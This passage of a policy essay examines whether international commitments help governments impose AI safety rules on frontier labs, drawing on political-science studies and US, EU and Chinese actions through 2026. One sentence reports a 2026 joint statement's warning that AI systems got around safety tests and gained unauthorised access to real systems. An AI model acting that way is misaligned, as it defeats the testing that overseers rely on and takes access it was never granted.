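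These data also show only which governments go to the IMF, not whether their reforms pass. The 2003 book measured a later outcome, economic growth, in 79 countries between 1970 and 1990. Countries in IMF programmes grew 2.35 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. Earlier studies had attributed such gaps to the troubles that drove countries to the Fund. Vreeland corrected for those troubles and for unobserved factors such as political will, and concluded that the programmes themselves reduced growth. The poorest people's share of income also fell. He lacked the data to include veto players in that correction, so the size of the harm is uncertain. If he is right that the programmes did harm, a leader can use the tactic successfully and still leave the country worse off.

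### Trade agreements and economic reform

Baccini and Urpelainen (2014), in *International institutions and domestic politics*, studied whether leaders of developing countries use trade agreements with the European Union or the United States to pass contested reforms at home. Such an agreement offers more than a loan does, because it gives exporters a reason to support reforms they might otherwise ignore and gives a powerful partner a way to punish backsliding.

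The 2011 draft *Democratization, New Leaders, and the Need for Economic Reform* predicts that trade agreements with the EU or the United States will appeal most to new leaders in new democracies, who face demands for growth but have a weak hold on power. It covers 140 countries from 1990 to 2007. In an average year, a country had slightly less than a 1 percent chance of opening talks on such an agreement. The chance was about five times as high if the country had recently become a democracy and had just changed its leader. The same combination did not make trade agreements with other partners more likely, which suggests that these leaders wanted more than trade. However, new leaders in new democracies are rare in the data, and the coefficient for the combination was not statistically significant.

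In the draft, Baccini and Urpelainen then looked for sudden jumps in reform. For each country, they fitted a trend to ten years of data and checked whether the next year departed from it. They counted a jump if it came during negotiations or within five years of signing.

| Reform | Pairs of partners with enough data | Pairs with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Laws protecting intellectual property | 49 | 20 |
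| Privatisation | 37 | 20 |
| Free movement of capital | 37 | 6 |
| At least one of the three | 51 | 30 |

At least one kind of reform jumped in 30 of the 51 pairs, but the test included no countries that had stayed out of negotiations, so those jumps might have happened anyway. Suppose each of the three kinds of reform had a 25 percent chance of jumping over so long a period without any effect from agreements. If those chances were independent, 58 percent of pairs would show at least one jump, compared with the actual 59 percent. Jumps were somewhat more common when talks followed a change of leader, at 10 pairs out of 15 compared with 20 out of 36, but that gap would have reversed if two fewer of the 15 pairs had shown a jump.

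Baccini and Urpelainen acknowledged that major powers may pick partners already willing to reform, and that leaders may pick agreements they expect to be easy to carry out. Their 2014 book used a stronger method, which they summarise in *Can trade deals spur economic reforms?* (Baccini and Urpelainen, 2015). They matched the negotiating countries to similar countries that did not negotiate, then compared how much each group changed. For example, if a measure of reform rose by 5 points among the negotiators and by 3 points in the matched group, they would attribute 2 points to the agreements. They found that agreements with the EU and the United States promoted privatisation, open service markets and protection of intellectual property. The evidence of an effect on the movement of capital was weaker.

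Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. If two countries have the same income and institutions but one president is privately more determined to reform, researchers using this method would still attribute the result to the agreement. The finding is therefore stronger evidence than a simple comparison of signers with non-signers, but weaker than an experiment would provide.

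The same analysis found only weak effects of IMF programmes on reforms of this kind. The governments Vreeland studied may have been eager for the Fund's help, but a government's eagerness to use outside pressure is apparently poor evidence that the pressure will change policy. Trade agreements may do better because they benefit some domestic groups. In South Africa, trade unions and the Communist Party criticised Nelson Mandela's economic programme, but Baccini and Urpelainen argue that the country's trade agreement with the EU made the programme easier to carry out, partly because European investment followed.

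Most of these reforms also gave companies more freedom, and large American and European firms had reason to lobby for them. The agreements helped leaders defeat protected domestic interests, but those leaders also had foreign business on their side. An AI safety rule would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies, so a government that used the same tactic to pass one would probably not have that support.

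### International rulings as political cover

A leader may prefer an outsider to make an unpopular decision. In *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, Allee and Huth (2006) studied this in territorial disputes, which governments can settle by negotiation or by submitting them to an international court or arbitrator. They argued that leaders who expect to suffer at home for conceding land voluntarily will seek the "political cover" of a legal ruling, so they can tell the public it left them no choice. Data on twentieth-century disputes supported this argument.

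This study tries to explain selection itself, since its outcome is whether a government chooses a court or negotiation. But its design cannot show whether a ruling protected the leader from blame, or whether the leader would have conceded without one. A government may also go to court because it expects to win. And the domestic opponents in a border dispute are usually nationalist voters and politicians, whose concerns differ from those of a company with a product to release.

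The idea could still apply to AI. A minister reluctant to stop a national champion from releasing a model might find it easier to act on an international inspector's finding than on the ministry's own. The minister would need to accept the inspector's authority before anyone knew what the inspector would find.

### Why American pressure moved Japan on some issues

*Gaiatsu* is a Japanese word for foreign pressure that brings about domestic change (The Diplomat, *The 2-Level Game in Japan's Agriculture Trade Negotiations*, 2023). In *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes* (1993), Schoppa asked why this pressure succeeds in some cases and fails in others. He studied the Structural Impediments Initiative, talks that began in 1989, in which the United States made several demands of Japan at once.

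Japan agreed to spend much more on public works and relaxed a law that let small shopkeepers hold up the opening of large stores. It did far less about cartels and *keiretsu*, groups of companies that hold one another's shares and favour one another as suppliers. The same two governments were bargaining over all of these issues in the same months, so a difference in national power cannot explain the pattern.

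Schoppa added to Putnam's account of reverberation and synergistic linkage by arguing that foreign pressure can also bring new people into a decision that a small group used to control, or offer a solution to a problem that people at home already recognise. Both effects depend on existing domestic support that has had no influence. Large retailers and shoppers stood to gain from a looser store law, but few influential people in Japan wanted to break up the *keiretsu*.

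Schoppa's study covers one pair of countries and a few issues. American officials chose the demands, perhaps favoring issues on which they had Japanese allies. Schoppa also had to judge afterwards which demands had hidden support, and allies are easier to find where the pressure worked. His later book, *Bargaining with Japan*, strengthens the negative result, though. Schoppa writes that neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration could compel Japan to end anti-competitive practices.

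Of the outcomes in these studies, changes to *keiretsu* practices are the most similar to control over a few very large firms. Foreign pressure failed there, which suggests that it may not be enough on its own to overcome opposition from AI labs. The comparison is less discouraging where some labs want the rule, because those labs have money and political access, and the opponents of the *keiretsu* had no domestic allies like that.

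### Experiments on international endorsement

In survey experiments, researchers avoid the selection problem by choosing at random which respondents learn about an international rule.

Katerina Linos used this method to study whether foreign examples help politicians win support for a policy at home. *Diffusion through Democracy* (Linos 2011) draws its evidence mainly from family policy. Chilton and Linos report that telling Americans that the United Nations recommended paid maternity leave, or higher taxes to pay for universal health insurance, raised support by around 10 percentage points or more. A recommendation from American experts had a smaller effect, as did the news that most developed countries already had such a policy. The UN's recommendations are not binding, so this result suggests that even a political declaration on AI might help a government argue for a policy at home.

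Other experiments with American respondents, which Chilton and Linos review, found effects of 4 to 20 points.

| What respondents learned | Effect on their opinions |
|---|---|
| Solitary confinement breaks treaties the United States has signed | Support for it fell by 4 points |
| Torture breaks American commitments | Support for it fell by about 6 points |
| Drone strikes break international law | Opinion moved 6 to 8 points against them |
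| A foreign polluter has broken a climate treaty | Support for trade sanctions rose by 14 points |
| The United Nations has approved a military intervention | Support for it rose by about 20 points |

The torture result in Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) is notable because many Americans already had firm views about torture. The solitary confinement study had an unusually careful design. It compared people who read about the treaties with people who read about human rights in general, so the 4-point difference measures what the legal commitment added.

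An experiment on the laws of war is relevant to the labs' argument about China. Telling respondents that an action would break international law moved opinion by 12 points. Adding a moral argument made no further difference, but adding that the other side had promised to obey the same law brought the total to 16. People seem more willing to accept a limit when their rivals have accepted it too. But the respondents were an online panel judging military conduct, so the extra 4 points are only a rough guide to how they would judge a limit on AI models.

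Several of the American studies found large shifts among Republicans, which surprised researchers who had assumed that international law matters mainly to Democrats. This finding could be useful to a president trying to win over conservative senators.

### Do people punish a broken promise?

Endorsement matters when a government is proposing a policy. Once the policy is in force, a commitment gives leverage only if breaking it carries a penalty, such as the disapproval of voters, which political scientists call an audience cost.

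Michael Tomz (2008) asked Americans about a proposed embargo on imports from Burma. According to Chaudoin, respondents who read that the embargo would violate international law were 17 percent more likely to oppose it than those who did not.

In *Promises or Policies?* (2012), a draft of an article published in 2014, Chaudoin asked whether such reactions come from a dislike of broken promises or from a view of the policy itself. He recruited about 3,500 Americans online and told them that an imaginary company was losing sales of metal brackets to a European rival, and that cheap imports would force the company to lay off workers. Some also read that restricting imports would violate trade agreements and lead Europe to sue at the World Trade Organization. Everyone then learned that the president had imposed the restrictions.

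Of the people who saw no argument against the restrictions, 68.8 percent approved of the president's decision. Approval was 10.8 points lower, at 58.0 percent, among those who read about the agreements. But when Chaudoin divided his respondents by their views on trade, learning that the president had broken an agreement had a strong effect only on those with no opinion, and a much smaller one on people who favoured or opposed free trade.

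The message mentioned both a broken promise and the threat of a lawsuit, so the drop may partly reflect fear of the consequences. A follow-up experiment supports that reading, since the prospect of foreign retaliation and a dislike of breaking the law both affected opinion more than inconsistency did. A government that wants its commitment to last would therefore do better to tell voters how a breach would hurt them than to appeal to the country's reputation.

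Chaudoin also gives a real-world example. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later pursued six Kenyan politicians over election violence. Kenyans judged the same commitment differently depending on whose politicians were accused. In a January 2012 poll, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy with the court's action, compared with 44 percent in the Central region, where some of the accused had strong support.

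### When commitments backfire or go unheard

Chilton and Linos conclude from the American studies that people with different prior beliefs on an issue respond in similar ways, but Chaudoin found that responses depended mostly on those beliefs. Chaudoin studied trade, which may be unusual because some respondents could imagine their own jobs at risk. His participants were also younger than the general population, with an average age of about 32. The disagreement matters for AI because a company's employees, investors and political allies have settled opinions.

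Trust in the international body also matters. *United Nations endorsement and support for human rights* describes an experiment in Pakistan in which some respondents were told that the UN had proposed reforms to women's rights. These respondents supported the reforms more than others did and were more willing to take action for them. The endorsement had no effect on people who already lacked confidence in the UN.

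The tactic can even backfire. Chilton and Linos report backlash in countries where politicians have made international law a partisan issue, such as Israel and Turkey. In experiments in Argentina, India and Israel, Yonatan Lupu and Geoffrey Wallace (2019) found that appeals to international law could increase support for government repression among Israelis. A lab that opposed an AI treaty would have an incentive to provoke a similar backlash, for example by calling the treaty foreign control of American technology.

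The American experiments may also overstate a commitment's effect, because they tell people about it who would otherwise never hear of it. At the end of Chaudoin's survey, a third of those who had read about the trade agreements could not pick that argument from a list of four. If a commitment raises support for an AI rule by 10 points among people who know about it, and one voter in five knows, overall support rises by 2 points. But some people in the comparison group already know, for example, that torture is illegal, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one.

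Someone at home usually has to publicise the commitment. Kobayashi and Heinrich (2025) studied opposition parties in this role, using experiments in the United States and Britain about travel bans that went against World Health Organization advice during disease outbreaks. Criticism from the opposition could reduce public support for a ban, but only modestly. Opposition parties also mention such advice only when it suits them. A legislator or rival company that wants an AI rule could likewise publicise a promise that the executive would rather ignore.

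The studies of governments and the studies of opinion both find that a commitment needs supporters at home. In the trade and Japanese cases, these were organised groups with money at stake, whereas the experiments found the clearest effects among ordinary people, often those with no firm view. Persuading such people may help in an election or a referendum, but it helps less when a committee is deciding a technical rule that few voters follow, which is where companies have the most influence.

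### What a test on AI would have to measure

None of these experiments dealt with AI, and an ordinary poll cannot take their place. If 70 percent of respondents favour an AI treaty, they may simply want strict rules and would be just as happy with a domestic law. Such a poll measures support for a policy, but it does not measure what a promise to other governments adds.

To isolate the effect of an international promise, a survey would describe the same rule to everyone, such as compulsory safety tests before a model's release, and tell a random half that their country had promised other governments to adopt it. Some respondents in each half would also read a lab's objection that the tests would help China. Some of those told of the promise would read that China had made it too. Researchers could then see whether the promise raised support, whether the objection cancelled the gain and whether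 China's participation restored it. Legislators and their staff would be better subjects than the general public, though harder to recruit.

We can guess at the outcome from existing results. Few people have settled opinions on computing-power thresholds, so a commitment might sway them if they heard about it. With or without one, people who already distrust AI companies would support the tests, and investors in the labs would probably oppose them.

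No survey can show whether a government would enforce a rule on three or four powerful companies. Cross-country comparisons will not settle the question either, because the methods used by Vreeland and by Baccini and Urpelainen require more countries with frontier labs than exist. Schoppa's design is more practical. Researchers could list the AI measures that one government discussed abroad in the same period, record beforehand who supported and opposed each at home, and see which became binding on the labs.

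## The AI record since 2023: what governments agreed abroad and did at home

Schoppa compared several demands that Japan faced in the same months, and American AI policy allows a rough version of that comparison. Since 2023, American officials have discussed model testing, incident reports and military use with other governments while making decisions about labs at home. If the commitments abroad gave them leverage, officials should have cited one in a domestic dispute, or a blocked rule should have passed soon after they made one.

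| Period | Abroad | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| July to November 2023 | G7 code of conduct; Bletchley Declaration | Labs' voluntary promises; President Biden's order on reporting |
| May 2024 | Companies' safety promises at the Seoul summit | Biden's order still in force |
| January and February 2025 | The US declines to sign the Paris summit's statement | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
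| June and July 2026 | First UN dialogue on AI governance | Voluntary access to models before release; export limits on two Anthropic models |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, without the US; Trump-Xi summit in Washington | Joint Commitment with six companies; appeals court upholds the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Paris Call, without the US; Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen; UN appeal | Tighter controls on chip exports |
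| Early December 2026 | G20 summit due in the middle of the month | Three proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of them law |

### Promises at Bletchley and Seoul

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised Biden that outsiders would test their models before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* added that the administration was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Biden signed the order on 30 October. It used a 1950 defence production law to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests to the government.

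The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers on the same day that Biden issued his executive order on AI. Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and joined the European Union in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The approaching summit may have hurried Biden's order, but the labs had made their promises months earlier and the order's legal force came from a domestic statute.

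At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No government undertook to enforce the promise. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. The Seoul promise may have made that law easier to pass, because the biggest labs already had such documents, but it is a state law and gave the federal government no power.

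Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. The Bletchley Declaration did not protect the order's reporting rule, because it did not require any country to have such a rule. Three weeks after the revocation, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement of a third summit, in Paris.

### Two calls that Washington did not sign

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that AI systems had recently got around safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and for evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious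 incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and help verify compliance.

The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies, and none of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring the tests. A minister who wanted such a law could quote the Call in cabinet but could not claim that the country had promised to pass one. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day. Most of the signatories were therefore asking for tests of other countries' models.

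France issued its own text, the Paris Call, seven weeks later. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French lab Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories promised shutdown mechanisms, shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta did not sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text was too weak.

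The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) as a press release. Government.nl published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry classed as a diplomatic statement. The signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Companies thus took part as partners of the governments that might regulate them.

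Under the Paris Call, OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to foreign governments. The US government had not joined those promises, so it would not be in breach of anything if either company broke them. France could complain, but it would need French or European law to impose a penalty.

The United Nations has held meetings and issued appeals. In July 2026 it held a dialogue in Geneva that the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) described as the first dedicated meeting of all members on AI governance. According to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.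 Such an appeal does not bind any state, but it may help a government win public support for a rule, as UN recommendations did in survey experiments.

### What Trump agreed with Xi

Trump's agreements with China's leader, Xi Jinping, involve the two governments that matter most for frontier AI, but they cover little of what labs do. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared the channel to a Cold War hotline, though it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

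Even so, the channel could give American officials a new argument at home. To warn China about an accident in an American lab, the government must first learn of it from the lab. If the United States promised to give these warnings, officials could argue that it needed a compulsory reporting rule to keep the promise. The strength of this argument depends on terms that the two governments have not made public.

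Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But its scope is uncertain because Bessent referred to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions" in the same sentence.

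### What Washington did at home

The American measure closest to the September Call is an earlier executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

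The order does not mention any international commitment. It refers to "adversaries" who might steal American technology, and to "our global AI dominance" as something that cybersecurity should protect.

Trump's advisers had disagreed about the measure. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, raised concerns. The White House had already invited top AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lawfare found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. If that was the draft Trump rejected, Sacks's objection delayed the order by twelve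 days but made little difference to its content.

A pledge made abroad can matter in a dispute like this, where officials wanted a measure and a colleague objected. But the United States had made no binding promise abroad to test models before release, so supporters of the order could not cite anything comparable to the Bonn pledge.

The binding measures of 2026 also had domestic legal grounds. The June directive on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models used existing export control powers. The Pentagon relied on supplier security laws when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation two to one in September. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court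 in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

The Shenzhen understanding may have given Anthropic an argument in this dispute. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons, and Trump has since agreed with Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions. Anthropic could cite the president's promise against the Defense Department, using its government's foreign commitment to defend its own independence. The argument would probably not help much in court, because a political understanding gives a company no rights. It also would not cover mass surveillance, Anthropic's other concern. And a promise to involve a human in launching an operation might still allow a weapon to choose its own targets once the operation began.

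Three days after the Washington summit ended, Trump met AI executives at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump also called an accord on super intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, let outsiders assess them and have a board committee review reports on their controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

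Trump called the promises "morally binding", Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but the government announced no way to enforce them. Asked how the government would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. The commission has treated broken public promises as deception in other industries, so it might be able to enforce some of these.

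Duball's account of the Joint Commitment gives more weight to domestic causes than to the Xi summit or the September Call. Safety concerns had grown after a series of AI security incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face over which OpenAI faces a class action, and several of the executives had called for slower development. The timing might still suggest that the summit or the Call prompted the commitment, and its outside audits resemble what the Call requested. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) welcomed the document as a step towards self-regulation. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but Duball reported that Trump still opposed legislation and that Congress was at an impasse.

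*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
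- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Congress could pass any of them without a treaty, and could add a clause on later agreements, like the one in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

On this evidence, the American measures fail the third part of the test. The binding ones rested on domestic law, and the testing scheme stayed voluntary. The evidence is incomplete, though, because officials often use foreign pressure in private. Carter's public orders on oil, for example, contain little about how his advisers used the Bonn pledge. Memoirs and interviews may yet show that Bessent or others used the talks with Xi in arguments with colleagues.

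### Governments with labs and governments without

The signatories of the two calls mostly lack frontier labs of their own, or have one that is smaller than its American rivals.

| Government | Leading AI developers based there | Position on the 2026 calls | Whose models its rules would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Signed neither | Chinese |
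| European Union | Mistral | Commission president signed the September Call | American |
| France | Mistral | Absent from the September Call; led the Paris Call | American, and Mistral's |
| Britain | Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company | Absent from the September Call | American-owned |
| Canada | Cohere | Signed both | American |

China regulated its companies before it signed anything on frontier AI. Its rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, more than two months before Bletchley, and require providers of influential services open to the public to undergo security assessments. The regulators based the rules on Chinese laws about cybersecurity, data and science. They also encouraged companies to help write international rules, so officials saw the domestic rules partly as something to promote abroad. In Washington, Xi said that AI should always remain "under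 human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government that can impose such rules on its labs needs little foreign help to overcome their opposition, which fits Drezner's view of centralised states.

The preamble to the European Union's AI Act supports the Act's accessibility rules by citing a UN convention that legally binds the EU and its members to protect people with disabilities. For the risks of the most capable models, the preamble refers only to "international approaches" that had identified dangers such as loss of control. EU negotiators agreed on the duties for those models in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. The summit may have helped the case for these duties, but they rest on the EU's own power to regulate its market.

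EU law is an outside constraint on member states, and in Moravcsik's cases it allowed French governments to defeat their own industries. On AI, however, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the EU's rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, because both worried about competitiveness, according to Chatham House, a British research institute. Governments can therefore also use international negotiations to protect their companies.

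The EU can apply its rules to American labs because they want to sell in Europe, much as New York and London could set terms for Japanese banks. But the EU has few resources compared with the labs. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026. Chatham House also thinks the EU has retreated from safety towards competitiveness, partly from fear of American retaliation. A middle power that wants to constrain American labs therefore has to worry about the American government as well as the labs.

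Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the first state institute for testing frontier models. Its Labour government promised to regulate the most powerful models but, according to Chatham House, concentrated on attracting American investment instead. Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. A British government with a solid majority can usually pass a law without foreign help, so an agreement would be more useful to Burnham if it convinced companies and the Treasury that Britain would not lose investment by regulating alone.

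Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed both calls. An earlier Canadian bill on AI lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) could help Carney argue for a new bill, but Stanciuc describes its terms as weak, which suggests that opponents could accept it and still reject a strict law.

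### Does Washington need a treaty?

Two analyses hold that the United States has no use for an AI agreement. Chatham House argues that the country "has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements" because it can regulate at home if it chooses. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that state or federal institutions could act fairly easily if there were real political momentum to change how companies develop AI. The two analyses may not be independent, since Chatham House cites Leicht elsewhere in the same chapter.

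This is largely right as a claim about law, and the executive acted quickly in 2026 when it wanted to restrict Anthropic. But Chatham House weakens its point by adding that governments lack the expertise and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently or to compel disclosure. Congress could give agencies that authority, but they do not have it yet.

As a claim about politics, Leicht's argument treats the United States as a single actor that either wants a rule or doesn't. Carter already had the legal power to lift oil price controls, but his promise at Bonn still helped settle a quarrel among his advisers. An international commitment is most useful to a faction that has a legal route to its goal but too few domestic allies to take it. Leicht's argument starts from a point when there is already enough momentum to act, so it leaves out the earlier period when a faction might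 need foreign help.

The comparison with Carter also shows why the tactic has been hard to use since 2025. Carter's economic officials helped shape what he promised abroad. In 2026, many of the Americans who want compulsory rules for labs are in Congress, which cannot sign an international agreement, while Trump, who opposes legislation, controls the negotiations. He would have to be at least willing to make a pledge like Carter's, and if he were, it would probably be quicker for him to stop opposing a bill.

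Foreign commitments could still matter, more narrowly, in disputes among Trump's own officials. Bessent worked on the incident channel before the Washington summit, and he has acknowledged disagreeing with the commerce secretary over chip exports. An official who wanted compulsory incident reports could seek a promise to China that the US could keep only with such reports. Sacks or a successor could object that the promise was unnecessary, but would then be arguing against something Trump had agreed with Xi.

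Foreign governments also need something to offer, as Germany and Japan had at Bonn. Leicht thinks middle powers have no comparable leverage over American AI policy, and that their proposals may look like attempts to catch up. That judgement fits the September Call, whose signatories offered Washington nothing in return for joining. It fits China less well. Congress cannot pass a law that restrains Chinese labs, so if American leaders decide they need such restraint, they will have to negotiate for it.

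Leicht expected serious international cooperation to come only in reaction to crises, and Chatham House makes a similar prediction. The agreements of autumn 2026 followed a run of security incidents, but they were modest. If these incidents were the kind of crisis both had in mind, they were not large enough to produce serious cooperation.

### Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

In American debates, people have more often used international politics to argue against rules for labs, saying that if the United States slows its companies, Chinese ones will overtake them. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News. Two months later, just after announcing the agreement with Xi on military decisions, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

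Advocates of caution accept part of this argument. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". He later proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one.

An American lab that pauses would lose less of its lead if its Chinese rival paused too. Suppose the lab is eight months ahead and produces two models a year. If it pauses for three months after each model while its rival continues, it loses six months of its lead every year and falls level after sixteen months. If both pause, the lead stays at eight months. The example exaggerates the loss if the lab can do other useful work during a pause. With a larger lead, the lab could pause for longer, which is one reason supporters of a slowdown may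 also support chip export controls.

The agreements between Trump and Xi do not address this problem. They provide a channel for incidents and a promise about military decisions, but do not restrict what Chinese companies train or release. Bessent stressed that the military promise had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

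A stronger agreement would depend on inspection. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, while Leicht thinks both sides face this obstacle. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but their belief in AI's competitive value makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

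Without an agreement, it is also hard to tell whether officials and executives who cite rivalry with China are sincere. Some may object only to unilateral limits and would accept a treaty that also bound China. Others may oppose any limit and use China as an excuse. A credible Chinese offer would help to separate the two groups, because the second would need a new objection. They might still cite foreign competition, though, as American banks did in 2023 despite the Basel accord.

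### Labs that ask for limits

Some requests for international rules come from the companies themselves. In September 2025, senior staff and founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among more than 200 public figures who asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). That autumn's declarations contain no such agreement.

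The requests grew more specific in 2026. Other major developers supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and slowed the company's development. OpenAI asked governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns, and leaders of OpenAI and Amodei's company, Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council that month.

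As DuPont's case suggested, one way to judge the labs is by whether they also support rules at home. Several say they do. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, on the day Trump signed the order with its voluntary scheme. In December the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for limits on frontier AI on the same day, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). OpenAI's leaders said labs should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems. Anthropic's Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators working inside the labs, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases.

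Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The charge is plausible for audits and paperwork, which large labs can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing as an objection to letting the government stop a company's training runs, since the government could use that power first against the most advanced labs. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives it particular reason to know this.

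The companies' political spending is more mixed than their statements. OpenAI's leaders have asked for limits in general, but its president helped finance a super PAC network that competes with a group that says it wants tighter regulation. Officials therefore cannot assume that OpenAI would support a particular bill.

A lab may sincerely want the rule it asks for, while the president and some of his advisers are among those blocking it. In that case, an international commitment could help Anthropic and its allies in Congress put pressure on the White House. The commitment would give them leverage over the executive more than it would give the government leverage over the lab that asked for the rule, although labs that opposed the rule would also have to obey it.

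The purpose of a limit also depends on whom it binds. A treaty between the United States and China could protect a cautious American lab from Chinese competition, while a federal statute could protect it from less cautious American rivals. An agreement among the labs alone would bind only those that joined and would carry antitrust risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

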